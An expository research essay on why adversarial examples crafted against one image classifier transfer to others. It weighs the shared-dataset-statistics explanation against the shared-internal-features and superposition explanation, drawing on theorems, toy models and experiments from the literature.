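# Shared Internal Features or Shared Dataset Statistics: Explaining Why Adversarial Examples Transfer Between Models

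## Adversarial transfer and the two explanations offered for it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. An image altered to fool one model often fools another that was trained separately, which researchers call transfer. Because of transfer, an attacker with no access to a model can train a substitute, alter an image to fool the substitute, and use that image against the target model.

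Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) give a typical case in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and shifted its pixels in the direction that most quickly raised the error of VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They then ran the shifted picture through three ResNets, classifiers of a different design. As the shift grew, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". They also perturbed a photograph of a pug towards the class "sea lion" and submitted it to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. The returned tags included "sea seal" and "ocean".

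Why adversarial examples transfer between models is still disputed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation of adversarial examples in general is widely accepted. One explanation for transfer in particular is that separately trained networks share internal features, and a rival explanation is that their training data share statistics.

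### Perturbations, attacks and the transfer rate

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model misclassify it. If x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Two common measures of the size of δ are the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value.

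The choice of norm matters because it determines how an attacker can distribute changes across an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 2/255 lets every value change by up to two of its 255 steps. If all of them change by that much, the L2 size is (2/255) × √3072, or about 0.43. An L2 limit of that size allows the same faint change, but it also lets an attacker change a single value by nearly half its range.

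The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which the usual reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write one round of it, for an L∞ limit of ε, as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

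Here 𝓛 is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. PGD moves every value a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε from its original back within that limit. Stevinson and colleagues repeat these two steps fifty times. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but to adjust the network's weights, which PGD leaves fixed while it changes the image.

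As written, the formula describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, so each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. In both targeted and untargeted attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model (some papers call it the surrogate) and then tries it on a separate target model.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the transfer rate as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) adds the condition that both models must have classified the original input correctly. Without this condition, the rate can be badly misleading.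 The copy of VGG-16 that Liu and colleagues used classifies 68.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so a perturbation that did nothing would appear to transfer to it on many of the images it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that all five of their networks classified correctly.

Even a properly filtered transfer rate depends on the size and aim of the perturbation as well as on the pair of models. Liu and colleagues measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Untargeted perturbations of about 1.2 to 1.6 transferred at most 16% of the time, while those of about 23 transferred between 61% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Random noise of the larger magnitude left every network at least 66% accurate, so size alone does not explain the misclassifications. Targeted perturbations of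 that magnitude produced the chosen class on another network in at most 4% of cases. That share rose to between 11% and 46% when the researchers computed somewhat larger perturbations on four networks at once and tested them on the fifth.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Both explanations of transfer are usually put in terms of "features", and much of the confusion between them comes from that word.

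Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an image is would be an example. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to have mean zero and unit variance, they call the feature useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

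They call it robustly useful if some positive correlation survives when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. From here on, *predictive pattern* means a useful feature in this sense, and *non-robust pattern* means one that a small perturbation can turn against the label. Whether a pattern is predictive is a dataset statistic, a regularity of the data distribution that exists whether or not anyone trains a network.

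Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" differently. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer and often just single neurons. Its best-studied examples are units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit preferring a different orientation. Stevinson and colleagues point to experiments in which changing the activations along a direction changed the model's output, which gives reason to think that the network uses the direction and that the direction does not merely correlate with the property. Here, an *internal feature* means a direction or unit that represents some property of the input and that the network uses in its computation.

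The two notions overlap. An internal feature computes a number from the input, so it is also a function of the input, which is how the glossary in *Zoom In* defines "feature". If it correlates with the label, it is also a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues connect the two notions as well, by taking a deep classifier's learned features to be the activations of the last layer before the output.

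Two networks can respond to the same predictive pattern without sharing internal features. Suppose that furriness predicts the label "dog". One network might have a single direction for fur. Another might instead have several directions for fine texture, soft edges and brown tones, which its final layer adds up into a signal that rises and falls with fur. A perturbation that fakes the pattern could fool both networks, yet a researcher comparing them direction by direction would find no match. Olah and colleagues raise a related worry about evidence for shared features. A detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated across images and still be importantly different features.

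### The explanations, and the case where nothing is shared

The internal-feature explanation is that a perturbation transfers because the source and target models have learned the same internal features, so a change that disturbs those features in one network also disturbs them in the other. The dataset-statistics explanation is that a perturbation transfers because both models exploit the same non-robust patterns in the data, whether or not their internal features are alike.

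Ilyas and colleagues hold a version of the dataset-statistics view. They argue that non-robust patterns are inherent to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from it will probably come to rely on similar ones. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that perturbations transfer between models trained on disjoint parts of a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues also write that any two models are likely to "learn similar non-robust features". They define features as functions of the input, though readers who study directions in activation space may take this as a claim about networks' internals.

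Stevinson and colleagues defend a version of the internal-feature view based on superposition, the packing of more internal features into a layer than it has dimensions. They hold that an attack transfers when two networks have arranged their features alike. In their account, correlations among inputs constrain this arrangement, which in turn determines which perturbations work and whether they transfer. The same regularity in a dataset can therefore appear in both explanations. It is the whole cause of transfer in the dataset-statistics explanation, whereas in the internal-feature explanation it leads to transfer only by making the networks arrange their features alike.

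A perturbation might also exploit a flaw peculiar to one model. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier that puts a large weight on a quantity that is of no use for classifying natural images, perhaps because of overfitting. A small change to that quantity makes the classifier err. There is no reason to expect another classifier to have the same flaw, so the perturbation should fail there. They call such flaws "bugs" and accept that they exist, but they count the fact that perturbations built to exploit bugs do not transfer as evidence for their own view.

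The anemone fish photograph seems to be a small natural example. When Liu and colleagues mapped how VGG-16 classified shifted versions of it, they found a small hole in the correctly classified region, where images close to the original were misclassified. The other networks had no such hole, and images from inside it do not transfer. This may be part of the reason very small perturbations transfer so poorly in their data.

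Weak transfer is not rare even with standard attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD perturbations transfer weakly between ordinary classifiers and more strongly between classifiers trained on adversarial examples. An explanation of transfer therefore has to allow for cases where it does not occur. One way to do this on the dataset-statistics view is to say that models can fail to learn a pattern that is present in the data. Engstrom and colleagues allow that some non-robust patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures.

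### Transfer as evidence for universality

Which explanation is right matters beyond computer security because it bears on the universality hypothesis, the claim that separately trained networks tend to learn the same internal features. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculative claim. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that they had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine detail in several vision architectures. They suggest that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, but would have to study each important model separately if the hypothesis is mostly false.

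Transfer looks like evidence that models share internal features. An attacker computes a perturbation from the source model's gradient, which depends on everything between that model's pixels and its output, and uses nothing from the target model. If the target model still fails far more often than under random noise of the same size, the two models must have something in common. They also often make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found that when a perturbed image fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, with 999 wrong labels available. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) concludes only that perturbations may carry information about the class the attacker is aiming for. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, goes further and claims that transfer would have been impossible if the models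 had learned different features.

Whether that last claim is true depends on what "feature" means. If features are predictive patterns, the claim is close to a truism. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models trained on separate subsets of the input values, where a perturbation made specifically for one model changes nothing that the other uses. If features are internal to the model, the claim needs a further argument, and it is false as a general statement about machine learning, because perturbations computed on a neural network can also fool a decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests on input values and has no activations, so it has no directions in activation space.

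*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. These models only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. They learn similar weights and so have similar adversarial examples. Calling this pattern of weights a "shared feature" would mean only that both models had fitted the same statistics.

None of this shows that neural networks fool one another without sharing internal features. It does lower the value of transfer as evidence that they share them. Observing transfer multiplies the odds on universality by

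$$\frac{P(\text{transfer} \mid \text{universality})}{P(\text{transfer} \mid \text{no universality})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that transfer is 90% likely if universality holds. If networks with unrelated internal features would show transfer only 10% of the time, observing it multiplies the odds of universality by nine. If shared dataset statistics would produce transfer 80% of the time even without universality, observing it multiplies those odds by only 1.125, which gives someone who doubted universality little reason to change their mind.

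Recent studies of transfer do not always separate the two explanations. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes attacks as exploiting feature representations that models share. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) suggests that common training data may lead detectors of different designs to learn "overlapping representations or non-robust cues". Its analysis did not measure representations directly, so it cannot determine which of these the detectors learn.

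Direct comparisons of networks' internals are better evidence on universality, and the results so far are mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compares circuits, which are sets of internal features and the weights that connect them, in pairs of large vision models. It finds that a few hundred shared features per pair are typically enough to recover 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how language models compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes did this in much the same way, while models from other families used visibly different internal methods.

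## The case for shared dataset statistics

The idea that models fail on the same inputs because they were fitted to the same data predates the terms "robust" and "non-robust" patterns. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. On their account, perturbations transfer because different networks resemble the same linear classifier.

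### One linear classifier behind many networks

If w is the list of weights in a linear classifier, a perturbation η changes the classifier's score by the dot product w·η. An attacker who may change each input value by at most ε changes the score most by moving every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. In an image with many pixels, faint changes can therefore add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

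Designers build deep networks from nearly linear components because such networks are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, a perturbation made for another network will also fool it as long as the perturbation is large enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient of its loss. Many directions meet that requirement, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions of the input space, and an image that fools one classifier should have a fair chance of fooling another.

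This does not explain why networks so often agree on the wrong class. To explain this agreement, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks "all resemble the linear classifier learned on the same training set". Because learning methods generalise, training this linear classifier on different subsets of the data gives similar weights, and so similar adversarial examples, as with the two logistic regressions described earlier.

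They tested the hypothesis on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They perturbed digits to fool a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They then gave the digits it misclassified to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident of a class only near a learned centre point. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time.

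Goodfellow and colleagues point out that most of that gap comes from how often each model makes a mistake. Among digits that both the maxout network and the simpler model got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 84.6% of cases, and the RBF network did so in 54.3%. The linear model is still the better match, but 54.3% is far above chance with nine wrong digits to choose from, even though the RBF network was supposed to be the non-linear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any two classifiers that misclassify a 4 will tend to call it a 9. That would also be a fact about the data, though not about linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

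Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved the part of this argument that concerns linear models. Take a training set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and let w* be the weights of the separator that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. Standard theory gives w* as a weighted sum of the training inputs, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and offset b, that labels the training set correctly. Then

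$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

because every term yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive when the classifier is right about example i. Moving an input along w*, against its label, therefore lowers its score under every classifier that fits the data, whatever method produced that classifier. Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution. With high probability, a single direction is adversarial for both on most of their training examples.

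The theorem guarantees a shared direction but not a small perturbation, because it doesn't limit how far along w* the attacker must go. Their experiments also count against the idea that networks resemble a linear classifier. They trained 50 small neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits. Perturbations computed on the networks often fooled other networks, and they fooled the linear models far more than random noise did. Perturbations computed on the linear models did only slightly better than random noise against the networks, but they should have worked if the networks were close copies of a linear reference classifier. The more defensible part of the 2014 argument is the claim that fitting the same data gives different models some of the same weak directions.

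### A perturbation that needs no model

Tramèr and colleagues went further and dropped the source model altogether. They averaged all the images in one class, averaged all the images in the other, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of attack:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\right), \qquad r = -\,\epsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

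The perturbation r moves each input a distance ε towards the other class. Computing r requires labelled data but no model, so if r fools a model, it cannot be because r carries information about another model's internal features.

Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this should work on models more complex than a linear one. It treats a classifier as a mapping φ, which turns the input into a list of numbers, followed by a linear layer that weighs those numbers. In a neural network, φ is everything up to the last layer. The weights of the last layer must point roughly along the difference between the class averages of φ(x). Also, moving the input along the difference between the class averages in pixel space must move φ(x) mostly along the difference between its own class averages. If both conditions hold, the shifted inputs fool the classifier with non-zero probability.

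That guarantee is weak, and the measured accuracies are more informative. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, then shifted the digits by an L2 distance of 4, an average change of about 0.14 per pixel. Some shifted images contain a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | φ keeps the direction of the shift |
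|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network (DNN) | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 99.9% | 76% | No |

Tramèr and colleagues also found that linear and quadratic models whose weights did not align with the difference in class averages were inaccurate on this task, so accurate models of these types are vulnerable. The attack also worked on non-image data. In DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, changing an average of fewer than ten attributes per app cut accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear malware detector and to 72% for a neural network.

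The class averages give one shared direction, but models can share many. Tramèr and colleagues took two fully connected networks trained on MNIST and looked for perturbations of L2 size up to 5 that were at right angles to one another. They found about 44 per digit that fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source network's perturbations fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found only about 15 directions that fooled the source, and about 2 of these also fooled the target.

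They also measured how far one can move from a digit before crossing a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. For a pair of fully connected networks, this distance was about 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and the two networks' boundaries were about 0.32 apart. Across different types of model, the boundaries were usually close in harmless directions too, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. One would expect this if the models had fitted the same statistics. However, shared internal features would also bring the boundaries together, so these measurements cannot rule them out.

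### Why training picks up brittle patterns

The difference between class averages is only one statistic. The framework of Ilyas and colleagues covers any function f of the input whose usefulness, E[y·f(x)], is positive. They picture a classifier as a weighted sum of such functions and give, as the simplest example of a training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\left(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\right)\right]$$

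Each function affects this loss only through its correlation with the label. The loss does not depend on how small a perturbation would reverse that correlation, so nothing in it favors a robust pattern over a non-robust one that predicts the label equally well. A dog's ears may seem a more natural clue to a person than a faint texture, but that does not affect the loss.

On this basis, they claim that classifiers trained on independent samples will probably rely on similar non-robust patterns. Their conclusion about transfer holds only if the second classifier uses the same patterns in a similar way.

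Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such patterns among linear functions, where one can calculate everything. Let f(x) = aᵀx/‖a‖_Σ, where a is a list of weights, the data have mean zero, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data. The usefulness that remains under attack is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

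For an attacker with an L2 limit, ‖a‖_* is the ordinary length of a. The amount subtracted is large when natural inputs vary little along a, because a small step by the attacker is then large compared with that variation.

Goh applied this to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used the principal directions in which those photographs vary as candidates. No single direction was both useful and non-robust. The directions that correspond to fine detail were fragile, but they were also only weakly related to the label. When Goh added many of these fragile directions together, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label, the sum was useful and non-robust. A non-robust pattern in real images may therefore consist of many weak cues that no one would notice individually. Goodfellow and colleagues had described a similar effect in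 linear models, where tiny changes to many pixels add up.

Goh also showed that mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one can satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust pattern, though this is hardly what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Suppose that x₁ predicts the label well and robustly, with class averages of +1 and −1, while x₃ is unrelated to the label and varies by only about 0.001. The function x₁ + 100x₃ is useful because x₁ correlates with the label, but it is non-robust because a change of 0.01 in x₃ moves it by 1, enough to cancel the average contribution of x₁. A perturbation aimed at x₃ would probably fail on another model, since there is no reason to expect that model to multiply x₃ by 100. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but reply that mixtures cannot explain the results of their experiments with relabelled datasets.

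### A worked example with two Gaussians

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case in which the non-robust pattern is easy to see. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best rule predicts the class from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This rule gives each direction a weight that grows with the distance between the classes and shrinks with the variance. A direction in which the classes are barely separated can therefore receive a very large weight if the points vary even less.

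Take two coordinates, with class means at ±(1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.0025, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. In the first coordinate the means are far apart, but so are the points within each class. In the second, the means are close together and the points are packed tightly around them. The best weights are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \left(\frac{1}{1},\ \frac{0.1}{0.0025}\right) = (1,\ 40)$$

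and this classifier is right about 98.7% of the time. Because the two clouds have the same covariance, no classifier of any kind does better. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84.1% of the time, and one that uses only the second is right 97.7% of the time. Any learner that aims at accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the second coordinate.

The cost shows in the distance from a class mean to the boundary:

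$$\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\|w\|} = \frac{1 + 4}{\sqrt{1^2 + 40^2}} \approx 0.125$$

For the classifier that uses only the first coordinate, this distance is 1.0, eight times as far. Goh's formula leads to the same conclusion. When an attacker can move each point by 0.125, the usefulness of the second coordinate falls from 0.89 to −0.22, while that of the first falls only from 0.71 to 0.62. So the second coordinate is a non-robust pattern and the first is a robust one, and anyone who knows the two clouds can work this out without training a model.

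Now let the attacker move every point by 0.2, either against the weights (1, 40) or straight towards the other class mean:

| Classifier | No attack | 0.2 against the weights (1, 40) | 0.2 towards the other class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier, weights (1, 40) | 98.7% | 9.0% | 96.3% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

Two networks trained on separate samples from these clouds would both end up near the top row if they were accurate. A perturbation computed on one would then fool the other. It would not fool a network that ignored the second coordinate, which is why the argument requires the networks to use patterns in a similar way.

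If two networks compute the same output for every input, they give the same answer to every perturbed input, however much their hidden layers differ, as in the earlier example of fur. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives the example of a network whose hidden representation has been rotated and whose final weights undo the rotation. Any attack on the input that fools the original network also fools the rotated one, even though their hidden representations differ.

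The clouds in the example leave the classifier open to attack because the data vary more in some directions than in others, while the attacker's measure of distance treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage in this model when the variance is the same in every direction. If both coordinates here had a variance of about 0.5, the best classifier would be about 92% accurate, and its boundary would lie about 1.0 from each class mean, as far away as the cautious classifier's. Ilyas and colleagues also show that training against perturbed inputs has a similar effect to evening out the variances. It leaves the estimated means unchanged but makes the classifier behave as though the second coordinate were noisier than it is, so the classifier gives that coordinate less weight.

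### What training does when the data come in clusters

In the two-Gaussian example, any sufficiently accurate model must rely on the brittle pattern. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study a harder case, where the data allow a network to be both accurate and robust. Their inputs have d dimensions and fall into k clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres are far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

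Frei and colleagues prove that, with enough data and both labels well represented among the clusters, training that brings the loss low enough leads to networks that generalise well and almost always fail against the same perturbation. That perturbation is a multiple of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} y^{(j)} \mu^{(j)}$$

which is the sum of the cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. The attacker subtracts it from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. Its direction depends only on the data distribution. It does not depend on the network's width or on the random weights from which training began. The size it needs is at most of order √(d/k), so with four times as many clusters the bound halves, whereas the distance between clusters stays at about √d.

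The perturbation works because the trained network is sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, even for an input that belongs to one cluster, so small pushes along each direction add up to a large change in the output. This result supports the dataset-statistics view, since a single perturbation that can be calculated from the data fools every network of this type that training might produce. However, the theorem applies to shallow networks and idealised data, and does not show that the perturbations found in deep image classifiers have the same origin.

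The same work complicates the view, because Frei and colleagues also construct by hand a network that classifies these data correctly and withstands perturbations of order √d. It has one hidden unit for each cluster, and each unit is active only when the input is near its cluster. *Feature Averaging* (2024) similarly shows that, on clustered data, gradient descent converges to a network about √k times less robust than one the researchers could construct. Standard training does not find the robust network, so the vulnerability comes from the training method as well as the data.

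### Which patterns a model will use

This leads to the main objection to the dataset-statistics view, which is that a dataset contains a vast number of predictive patterns and its statistics alone do not determine which of them a given model will use. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) considers the kind of clustered data that Frei and colleagues used, but replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Training then favours robust networks, and the shared weakness goes away even though the data are the same. The experiment with 3s and 7s raises the same problem in practice, because the convolutional network was the most accurate of the four models and still classified 76% of the shifted digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues also built an artificial dataset on which linear and quadratic models pick up different patterns, and perturbations do not transfer between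 them.

Supporters of this view can explain the convolutional network result fairly easily, since the difference between class averages is the simplest statistic to attack and there is no reason to expect it to be the most damaging. In the two-Gaussian example, moving points towards the other class mean barely hurts the best classifier, while moving them the same distance against the weights (1, 40) ruins it. Both directions are statistics of the data, but the second also accounts for the covariance. A convolutional network may likewise resist a shift of the class averages and be vulnerable to some subtler regularity. The two convolutional networks that Tramèr and colleagues compared did share weaknesses, since about 68% of perturbations computed on one fooled the other. However, nobody has specified the subtler statistic for such networks, so this explanation was fitted to the result after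 the fact.

In reply to the wider objection, Engstrom and colleagues concede that adversarial examples are not "purely a result of the dataset" and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim only that the dataset plays a part that cannot be removed, and they cite an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept the training method the same. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist perturbations responded almost as it did to the training image. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. It was accurate on normal test images and much harder to fool than a network trained the same way on the original images. When they used a non-robust network to make the altered images, the new network was accurate but had almost no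 robustness.

This rules out the idea that standard architectures and training methods produce vulnerable networks whatever the data. It is weaker evidence that statistics alone matter, because the researchers changed the images' statistics by using one network's hidden layer to decide which patterns to keep.

If the training method matters too, the dataset-statistics view can still explain transfer as long as common methods favour the same patterns. There is some evidence that they do. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports that a network first separates classes by simple statistics, such as the average and covariance of the pixels, and only later by more complex ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this by editing images of one CIFAR-10 class so that their averages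 and covariances matched those of another. At some stage in training, every network tested assigned many of the edited images to the second class. A ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, did so for more than 40% of them after about 1,000 training steps. Picking classes at random would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit should score even lower. Swin Transformers, which have a quite different architecture, showed the same pattern, and network size made little difference.

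The effect fades, however. By the end of training, networks often assigned fewer than 10% of the edited images to the second class, so they must depend on statistics beyond averages and covariances. The edits were also much larger than adversarial perturbations. Belrose and colleagues found that different architectures learn simple statistics in a similar order early in training, but their experiment does not show whether finished networks also agree on the subtler patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit.

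On this amended view, transfer depends on both the data and the models' shared inductive bias, meaning their tendency to favour some predictive patterns over others.

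## The case for shared internal features

Even with a shared inductive bias, the dataset-statistics view does not explain how a faint change to an image produces a wrong answer inside a network. Supporters of the internal-feature view propose that this happens through superposition, which lets an attacker disturb one feature through many others.

### Superposition and interference

A layer with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. Under superposition it represents more than n features, so some of their directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest.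 When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

The cost of this packing is interference. Suppose feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer then holds h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and a later layer measures feature j by taking a dot product:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

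The first term is the correct value and the sum is the interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31 and the others about −0.81. Activating one feature at strength 1 makes its two neighbours appear active at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels these false positive readings, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. This works as long as few features are active at once. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, that feature appears active at 0.62, and the bias no longer fully cancels the error.

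Ordinary inputs rarely activate such combinations, but an attacker can produce them deliberately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of 100 dimensions holds a target feature and 400 others, each of which overlaps the target by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. On an ordinary image, ten of the others might be active at strength 1. Their contributions have mixed signs and typically add up to about 0.3. An attacker who shifts all 400 by just 0.05, each in whichever direction raises the target, changes the reading by

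$$400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$$

which is twice what the target would read if it were really present at strength 1.

Gorton and Lewis add that the error can grow from layer to layer, because the activations an attacker corrupts in one layer are the inputs to the next. They also think adversarial perturbations look like noise to people because the features an attacker shifts may have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

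### Superposition and vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations up to a tenth of the average size of an input. They could calculate these perturbations directly because they knew the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey discussed below, reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a gradient attack, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks on features of varying sparsity, because networks use more superposition when features are mostly absent.

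Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs pass the attacker's gradient.

They then ran the experiment in reverse. Adversarial training, which mixes perturbed inputs into the training data, made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

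Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders instead of counting features directly. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations using a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. This should be harder when the layer has more superposition. Among versions of ResNet18 trained to resist perturbations of different sizes, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error with the same number of active directions. In the last stage, PGD images activated an average of 351 dictionary directions, compared with 126 for clean images. However, they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness.

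Another study with sparse autoencoders found contrary evidence. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of "effective features" from how evenly activation was spread over the autoencoder's dictionary. Adversarial training cut this number by up to 60% in ten-class tasks but as much as doubled it in two-class tasks. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. If these estimates are right, a network can become more robust without reducing superposition.

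The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the two studies use different proxies for superposition and that both have weaknesses. It concludes that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

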